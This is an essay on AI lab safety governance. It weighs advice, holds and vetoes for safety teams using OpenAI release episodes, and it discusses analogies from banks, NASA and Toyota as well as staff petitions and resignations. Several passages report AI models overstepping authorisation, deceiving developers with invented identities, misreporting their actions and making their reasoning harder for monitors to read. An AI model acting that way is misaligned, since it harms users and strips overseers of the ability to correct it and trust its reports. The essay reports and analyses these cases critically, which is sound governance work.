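Laws against retaliation make it safer for an employee to object to a release, but the lab can still launch the model immediately. A safety team with the power to stop a release could make the lab wait. OpenAI's safety advisers lack this power, and a single officer at Anthropic has something close to it. Two early episodes at OpenAI suggest what can go wrong when a safety team lacks this power.

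### A skipped approval and a rushed test

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. Kevin Roose reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged the test had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models. It later confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test in advance.

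Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) reports that the news reached OpenAI's independent directors when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Nobody has said publicly who at Microsoft decided to go ahead.

The joint board had the strongest formal power of all, since a release needed its approval, but Microsoft could run the test without asking it. A veto therefore needs a mechanism to enforce it, such as a system that prevents engineers from putting a model on public servers until the reviewers have signed off.

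Before launching GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, OpenAI rushed the tests for catastrophic risks that it had recently promised in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) that leaders had set the launch date in advance and that staff were invited to the launch party before testing began. The preparedness team squeezed the tests into a week. One member of the team considered them sufficient but admitted that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

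Deepa Seetharaman puts the time at nine days in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) and adds that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's own assessment, published in August 2024, rated persuasion a medium risk, which was low enough for release under the rules at the time. The complaints about the pace came from safety staff, mostly anonymously and after the launch. It is not public whether anyone formally asked for more time or who gave final approval.

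A veto might not have changed anything here, because the team finished its tests and passed the model. The team seems to have needed a veto less than it needed another week or two.

### The pause in August 2026

Two years later, OpenAI did slow down. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

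OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day and stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

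The concern came from internal evaluations and "expert assessments", but OpenAI has not named the people or teams behind them. The relevant rule was the Preparedness Framework's requirement for safeguards during development. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not said who made the decision, and OpenAI's later posts on Astra do not name anyone either.

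The threshold and the Hugging Face incident probably both contributed to OpenAI's two-week break in training. OpenAI dates the break to the aftermath of the incident, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. A lab that had not just embarrassed itself in public might have interpreted "cannot rule out" less strictly.

Still, the rule partly substituted for a safety team's veto. Unlike the Challenger engineers, OpenAI's testers did not have to prove the danger. Later tests supported their caution. Astra wrote working attacks far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

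### The release in September

The decision to release Astra on 3 September was different because the framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no test can determine what is sufficient.

OpenAI could point to good results. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would still need to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and began to monitor Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools.

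That monitoring depends partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. On launch day OpenAI reported that Astra could control this reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. The company was therefore relying more widely on a safeguard that was getting weaker. Its defence was that the tests were adversarial, that it had seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and that it regarded the model's own good behaviour as the main protection, with monitoring as an additional one.

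This reasoning is coherent, but it relies heavily on tests of the model's behaviour, and tests elsewhere soon gave a less reassuring result. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson's (2026) summary of the findings in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so nobody can be sure it would do the same outside one, though it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

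OpenAI's own testers had found the problem with monitoring. The company has not said whether any of them wanted to postpone the release, or who approved it.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what the user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). These faults are worse together, because a user cannot correct an agent that oversteps and then conceals it.

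Here the public at least knows that the concern came from OpenAI's tests and that Jain explained it. But OpenAI has not said whether Jain made the decision, recommended it or only announced it. It is also unclear what rule OpenAI applied. The capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, while both regressions concern what it tends to do. When OpenAI approved the first Astra, it wrote that safeguards for a Critical model must also cover unauthorised actions by the model itself, so the same standard may have ruled out the new version. Or the company may simply have thought the model was not good enough to sell.

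Outside experts welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to establish how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI could therefore have stopped the release unnecessarily, though it would probably have lost little by it, since it plans to build later versions from the same base model.

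The cancellation is the best evidence that a lab can stop its own release without giving anyone a veto. It had drawbacks for OpenAI, which was about to hold its annual developer event, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI's situation made the decision easier. It already had a strong model on the market, governments and the press were watching it closely, and "worse than the last one" is an unusually easy result to explain to an executive. It would be harder to cancel a model like GPT-6 Astra, which was, roughly speaking, safer than its predecessor in most respects and more dangerous in one.

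### What each power would have changed

The main difference between advice, a hold and a veto is what happens if the safety team objects to a release and nobody changes their mind. The release goes ahead at once if the team can only advise, later if it can impose a hold, and not at all if it has a veto.

A two-week hold on GPT-4o would have given the testers more than twice the time they had, and a veto would have added little to that. With the hold, OpenAI would have lost the chance to launch a day before Google's annual developer conference, a real loss to the company but hardly one to the public.

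The institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra came out 25 days after launch. With a one-month hold, the people who decided on the release could have seen the findings beforehand, if the institute had access to the model during that time. The findings might not have changed the decision, but OpenAI would have had to answer them before release.

A veto over GPT-6 Astra would have been more powerful and harder to use well. Suppose the safety team had refused to approve the release until monitors could read the new model's reasoning as reliably as the old one's. If models generally get better at controlling their reasoning as they become more capable, that might never happen, and the team would in effect have banned every later model. Perhaps someone should make that decision, but it is much broader than deciding whether one product is ready.

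### The case for a veto

Commercial pressure is the most obvious reason to give a safety team more than an advisory role. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI until he resigned in May 2024, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Lawfare. His team had also struggled to get enough computing power. Leike was not a neutral witness, since he had just lost an internal argument, but the executives' reported reply to the two employees who warned about monitoring in 2026 gave a similar impression.

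Even a careful executive can give too little weight to the danger of a release when also weighing the launch date, the expected revenue and a rival's next model. Those are all fairly definite, while the danger is uncertain and would fall mostly on people outside the company. A safety team's veto takes the decision away from the person under the most pressure to release.

Giving a safety team a veto does not remove the pressure to release. Safety staff at AI companies often own shares too, work beside people who have spent months on the model, and know that stopping it would disappoint everyone. The GPT-4o testers had no sales target, and they still passed the model on schedule. Someone with a veto will also face the argument that a more careless rival will release a model if the lab does not, and will have no better answer to it than the chief executive has.

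A second argument is that the people who know most about the danger tend to rank lowest, as Thiokol's engineers did. Those who run the tests see the odd transcripts, the experiments that failed for no clear reason and the results that came close to a safety limit. A chief executive sees only a paragraph about them in a summary.

This is a good argument for making sure the testers are heard, but a weaker one for letting them decide. Knowing how a model behaves is different from knowing how much risk is acceptable, which also depends on the needs of hospitals that want stronger security software, how competitors are likely to behave, and what the company could do if something went wrong after launch. A specialist in biological weapons has no special insight into these factors, but neither does the average product manager. If the safety team doesn't decide, the decision usually falls to someone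 who knows less about the danger and gains more from the launch.

### The case against a veto

A person whose only job is to prevent harm will probably be too cautious. If a safety team approves a model that later helps someone attack a power grid, everyone will know who approved it, but if the team blocks a harmless model, nobody will find out that it was harmless. The team also gets no credit for the benefits of a release, so it has little reason to take even a small risk for a large gain.

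A lab can reduce this bias without taking away the team's power to stop a release. It can limit the veto to conditions set in advance, such as a crossed threshold with no tested safeguard, and require the team to publish its reasons inside the company. Or it can replace the veto with a hold, so that stopping a release has a downside for the objector too. Making the safety team responsible for revenue as well would be worse, since it would recreate the conflict the veto was meant to solve.

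So far, there is little sign that safety teams at AI labs are overcautious. The known complaints are about teams with too little time, computing power or influence. This is weak evidence of what these teams would do with a veto, because none of them has had a strong one for long. But too much caution is not the most pressing problem.

Capture is a more serious objection. A chief executive who appoints the safety officer holding the veto can choose someone agreeable, or replace someone who isn't. The veto would then go unused, and every launch would have the approval of an officer who only appeared independent. That would be worse than giving the officer a purely advisory role, because outsiders would put more trust in the approval. The remedy is to protect the officer's tenure with a fixed term, removal only by the board, and a published reason for any early departure.

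### Who would hold the power at OpenAI?

OpenAI's preparedness team would be the natural candidate, but its leadership has changed repeatedly. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over after the first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work, and later left the role too, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to run the team in February 2026 and stayed in the job for about five months. These moves may all have had innocent reasons, but someone who leads the team for only two or three launches has little time to build the standing needed to stop one.

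The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, which OpenAI disputes. A spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both accounts describe senior people who each look after one kind of risk, but they differ on whether these people still form a team.

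There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out. A central team's warnings can be filed and ignored, while specialists who sit with the engineers can have a flaw fixed the same day. But this arrangement makes a veto awkward. If each specialist can stop a release, the lab has several vetoes and a greater chance of false stops. If only Jain can, the veto depends on one person. OpenAI had also moved its safety work back into its research organisation in July, so whoever holds the veto would sit inside the part of the company that builds the models.

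David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, would call this a lack of redundancy. He resigned in early October after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his former job as leading transparency work on the safety team. He objected that OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then repairs its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He argued that those failures grow as models become more capable.

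Robinson wants labs to learn from nuclear power stations and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He said AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

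A second layer helps only if it can fail separately from the first. An adviser who reads the same report as the chief executive will tend to miss the same things, with or without a veto. To provide real redundancy, the second group would need to be able to run its own tests, or at least see the raw results. Robinson also thinks that new rules alone would not be enough because the trouble lies in the company's culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He saw a dozen launches up close, so his view deserves some weight as evidence that a veto would not solve the problem by itself.

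### Bank risk officers

Banks have employed people to restrain profitable colleagues for much longer than AI labs have. Many banks have a chief risk officer, who monitors how much the bank could lose and challenges traders and lenders who want to take on more risk.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored just over 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among its five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Their shares also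 lost less on the worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with smaller losses on such days the next year.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

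Both studies suggest that rank and reporting line matter, but neither shows that they caused the better results. A bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time. That rules out permanent differences between banks, but a bank that became more cautious might have both given its risk officer more power and taken fewer risks. Neither study tested a veto, and both measured harm to the bank and its shareholders, whom the risk officer already works for. An AI lab's safety team has to protect people outside the company, sometimes at the shareholders' expense, so it could expect less support from its board.

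By contrast, in a third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large US banks went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives (financial contracts whose value depends on other assets) after appointing chief risk officers. They suggest that the officers wanted to get the most profit for a given amount of risk, and that other managers grew less careful once risk had become someone else's job. The same could happen at a lab, where product managers might stop worrying about safety because they expect the safety team to step in. The three studies are compatible if risk officers do little good unless they have enough rank and independence to contradict people.

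### NASA after Columbia

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended in its 2003 report that NASA set up an independent technical authority. It would be the only body that could grant waivers from technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Before the Challenger accident, Lawrence Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on his own project. Under the board's proposal, a manager in his position would have had to ask for the waiver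 from someone who gained nothing from an on-time launch.

NASA created its technical authority, then revised it within a few years. Engineers and safety specialists with this authority now work alongside the projects they check, but have separate funding and a separate chain of command. If they disagree with a project manager, the dispute goes up both chains, if necessary as far as NASA's administrator, but in most disputes they can't veto the manager's decision themselves. NASA's project rules let the manager "proceed at risk" in the meantime, but the manager must make sure the next level up knows.

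The system faced a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them. They did not fight the decision because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

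The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, since shuttles had also come home safely with damaged O-rings. But he knew exactly what his experts feared, unlike those who had the final say on launching Challenger. The two objectors also accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station. A lab can arrange a similar fallback if it first releases a model to only a few customers and runs it on its own computers, where it can switch the model off. It loses that fallback once it publishes the weights, so an objection to publishing them should count for more.

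### Toyota's line-stop cord

Toyota lets people who rank far below a chief engineer stop production. A cord runs along the assembly line, and any worker who notices a defect is supposed to pull it. A light goes on, a chime sounds and a team leader comes over while the line keeps moving. If the two of them solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, the leader cancels the alarm. If they don't, the line stops automatically.

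Kazuhiro Mishina described the system at Toyota's plant in Kentucky in a Harvard Business School case, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992). Workers pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and typically only one of those pulls stopped the line. Most objections therefore disrupted production very little, and pulling the cord was an ordinary part of a worker's job. It also matters that the line stops by default if the team leader doesn't turn up or cannot decide, which is the reverse of OpenAI's default for releases.

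The cord works well for training runs and internal tests. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alarms works in nearly the same way, with the pause as the default.

The power to stop work is less suited to model releases than to assembly lines. A loose door handle is easy to see and takes a minute to fix, while people can argue for weeks about whether a model will deceive its users. Assembly workers also get thousands of chances a year to practise, while a lab's safety team gets perhaps four or five. Anyone who stopped a release would attract attention and have to explain the delay to the whole company. A lab could make this easier by allowing short holds for modest reasons, such as needing three more days to repeat a strange result, and by sending someone senior to help as soon as a hold begins. Safety staff would then get some practice in stopping a launch, and executives in tolerating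 it, before a case as difficult as GPT-6 Astra.

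## What do staff petitions, open letters and public resignations change?

Most of a lab's employees do not work on a safety team and cannot hold a release. They can still sign a petition, publish an open letter or resign in public. These protests work only if the people in charge learn something from them or stand to lose something by ignoring them.

### What a signature tells a chief executive

A chief executive can learn from a petition roughly how many employees care about an issue, and guess how many might leave. The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the people complaining could easily go elsewhere. But the people who care most also tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its keenest critics.

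An executive can learn much less from a petition about how likely a harm is, because a lab's employees don't judge independently. Most have read the same incident report and talked to the same colleagues, so the thousandth signature adds hardly any information. A large group can judge very well when its members judge independently. If 1,001 people each have an independent 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, a result that goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet. Unlike a vote, a petition also counts only the people who agree. The rest may disagree, be afraid to sign, or never have opened the email.

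Employees can also learn from a petition that their colleagues share their concerns. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by staff of several AI companies, because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An engineer who has worried in private may take more risks after finding out that 300 colleagues have the same worry.

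### Two letters that worked

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The following spring, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and within days Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons.

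Only about one employee in twenty had signed, but the circumstances favoured them. The contract was small for Google, and its competitors wanted to hire the engineers who objected. The demand was clear, and Pichai could meet the first half of it by letting the contract expire, since Google had not yet decided whether to renew.

Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its senior executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google had never needed its employees' consent to change the principles, so the signers who had won the pledge had no say in whether the company kept it.

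OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The staff had this leverage because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its researchers and the board could still reverse its decision.

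The employees also had money at stake. The crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. That doesn't prove they signed for the money, since many trusted Altman and the board had told them almost nothing about its reasons. Still, the most powerful staff protest yet at an AI lab weakened the one body that could overrule the chief executive. Anyone who wants to give employees more power for the sake of safety should first find out what the employees want.

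### Three letters with less force

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" open letter. According to the South China Morning Post article *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, and asked for protection from retaliation. Only four of them still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Four people couldn't credibly threaten a mass resignation, but legislators could also provide the procedure they wanted. California's whistleblower rules and the federal bill now before the Senate address some of the same concerns. The letter may have helped bring about these measures, though OpenAI's agreements had already caused a scandal the month before.

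The next large protest, early in 2026, was about military use. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to back Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, they wanted both companies to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They believed officials were trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in, which would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. But TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that OpenAI and Google were reportedly already negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement, which it said respected both limits. The letter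 may have strengthened OpenAI's position on those two points, but it did not lead to the joint stand the signers wanted.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down the automation of AI research. It did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted only the option of a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, which makes the petition closer to joint lobbying than to a staff protest.

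The list of signers kept growing after the launch. A GitHub user's copy from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. It includes 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 five days later, and Korbak and colleagues put the eventual number from OpenAI at 394.

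Within two months, several things the signers might have hoped for had happened. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. On 12 September Amodei, in an essay, and Altman, in a public commitment, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and the White House had backed similar steps for the whole industry.

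It is harder to say how much of this the petition caused. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He borrowed the petition's language for his title and linked to it, but did not give the petition as a reason. The attack was probably the main cause, and the petition probably gave executives who were already worried a mild word for slowing down and some assurance that their rivals' staff would support it.

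| Letter | Demand | Signers | Response | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000, or 5% of Google's staff | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons | Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700, or about 95% | Altman returned and most of the directors left | Altman still runs OpenAI |
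| Right to Warn, 2024 | Freedom to report risks without retaliation | 13, only a few of them current staff | No direct concession on the full list of demands | Partial legal protection in California |
| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Refuse two military uses | Hundreds, a small share of Google's staff | OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon | Too early to tell |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI | More than 1,300; probably under a tenth of OpenAI's staff | Executives adopted the idea and promised access for evaluators | Evaluators at Anthropic; no binding limit on pace |

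The share of staff who signed does not predict the outcome very well. Google's employees got most of what they wanted although only 5% of them signed, because those who signed were hard to replace and asked for something Pichai could do himself. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included many of the most sought-after researchers in the world, but they addressed their demand to a government, which was not their employer.

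None of the five letters asked a lab to hold back a particular model. Timing is probably one reason. GPT-4o would have been public by the time a few hundred people had read a draft and agreed on the wording. Astra's four weeks were long enough for a petition, but it is hard to organise colleagues around test results that many of them haven't read.

### Can employees still threaten to leave?

Amodei thinks that individual recruits' choices influence labs more than most people realise. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and he has an incentive to tell this story because it makes Anthropic's success good for everyone. But the mechanism is believable, because a rejected offer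 immediately deprives a lab of someone it wanted to hire, and the candidate has no job there to lose.

Fear of losing staff may also have influenced OpenAI's pause in August 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Axios does not say why they left, and Freedman is an outsider, so it is only a reasonable guess that this fear influenced OpenAI's leaders.

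Employees' leverage may not last. Nolan notes that in June 2026 Anthropic reported its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code it merged. The more of the work a model can do, the less a lab loses when a hundred engineers walk out. A few researchers with rare judgment will keep their leverage longer than others. Employees who want a lasting right to see evidence or to be heard before a release are in a better position to ask for it now than they will be once research is mostly automated.

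### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

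In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race cuts corners or skips steps in its oversight. He left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before he quit.

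The replies from Coxon's colleagues were more informative than his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models act as intended), publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Neither was leaving the company, and their statements are good evidence that specialists inside it are seriously worried. They are weaker evidence about the danger itself, because Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a test result.

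The size of Coxon's enormous audience is not evidence that the warning is true. Jan Leike's similar announcement in 2024 drew about 6 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Coxon made nearly the same argument to a public that had changed. Lichtenberg points to growing anger about data centres, and Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, to the Hugging Face incident and the year's scientific breakthroughs. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false warnings can spread this way equally easily.

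Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, Solender reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Their proposals ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a special committee on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI. But congressional leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026). Sanders and Casar introduced their bill that month, but it has not become law.

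*I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic's Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They agreed about the danger but much less about what to do. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei's essay, published four days after the resignation, said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

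No lab is known to have held back a model because of Coxon's resignation. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, Saachi Jain gave two test results as the reason. The resignation made it easier for politicians and other employees to talk about extinction in public, which may matter a lot in the long run. But now that Coxon has left, he can no longer use the threat of leaving as leverage, and he won't have access to the next model's results.

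### How much should a protest count?

Decision-makers have good reasons to discount these protests. Signers are self-selected, and some companies recruit people who already worry about AI, so their staff are more likely to sign. Almost half of the first day's signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* came from Anthropic, although Google is many times larger. The signers may still be right, since people who understand the technology well may be drawn to a company that takes its dangers seriously. To learn what its staff think, including those who disagree with a petition, a lab could run an anonymous survey and publish how many people answered.

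Many signers also lack direct evidence. The list includes a recruiter, a network engineer and someone who sells software to governments, alongside people who lead safety teams. Most of them probably know more about AI than the public does, but they may not have seen the relevant tests. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face incident did so by email, without a petition. Their email was more useful to a decision-maker than a thousand signatures because it named a specific weakness that someone could check. A chief executive who receives a petition should therefore find the few signers who work on the problem and ask what they have seen.

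The objection about money is more complicated. Employees with shares usually gain from a fast launch, so a warning from them goes against their interest and deserves some extra trust. Coxon gave up his unvested shares, which is decent evidence that he was sincere. But employees of a leading lab may also gain from rules that slow everyone at once. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without losing their commercial advantage. Fortune reports that some sceptics suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. A shared interest in slower competition doesn't refute the warning, but it is a reason to consider what the signers are asking for as well as how frightened they are.

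Sceptics also raised politics, noting that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared it almost immediately. paddo replies that anyone leaving with a message would arrange some publicity, which seems right. Coordination may reveal something about Coxon's aims, but it doesn't change whether his claims are true. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains more fairly that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do, although he did suggest the temporary ban. Security experts whom Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) thought that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

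The protests over Maven and "We Will Not Be Divided" were political from the start. Whether a company should help an army choose targets is a moral question. Engineers have no special authority to settle it for everyone else, but neither do Pichai and Altman, and employees may reasonably refuse to build something they find wrong. A lab should distinguish these petitions from ones about whether a model is safe to release. A petition against military work only has to show how many people object to it, but signatures can't settle whether a model is dangerous.

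### Should employees have seats on the board?

Petitions depend on a favourable moment, so a lab might instead give its staff a permanent vote. Many German companies have had to do something similar for decades, letting workers elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives.

Critics have long argued that giving workers board seats scares off investment. Workers may use their power to demand a larger share of the profits after the owners have paid for a new factory, and owners who expect this will not build it. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested the argument in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats, whatever their size. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while existing ones stayed under the old rule. Companies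 founded shortly before and shortly after the reform were otherwise much alike, so the economists could compare them almost as if the seats had been assigned at random. As a check, they also looked at limited liability companies founded at the same times, for which the rule had not changed.

The companies with worker directors invested more and did more of their production themselves. Wages did not rise relative to those at similar companies, and there was no clear effect on profits. The researchers suggest that regular contact between workers and owners in the boardroom may make it easier to agree on long-term investment.

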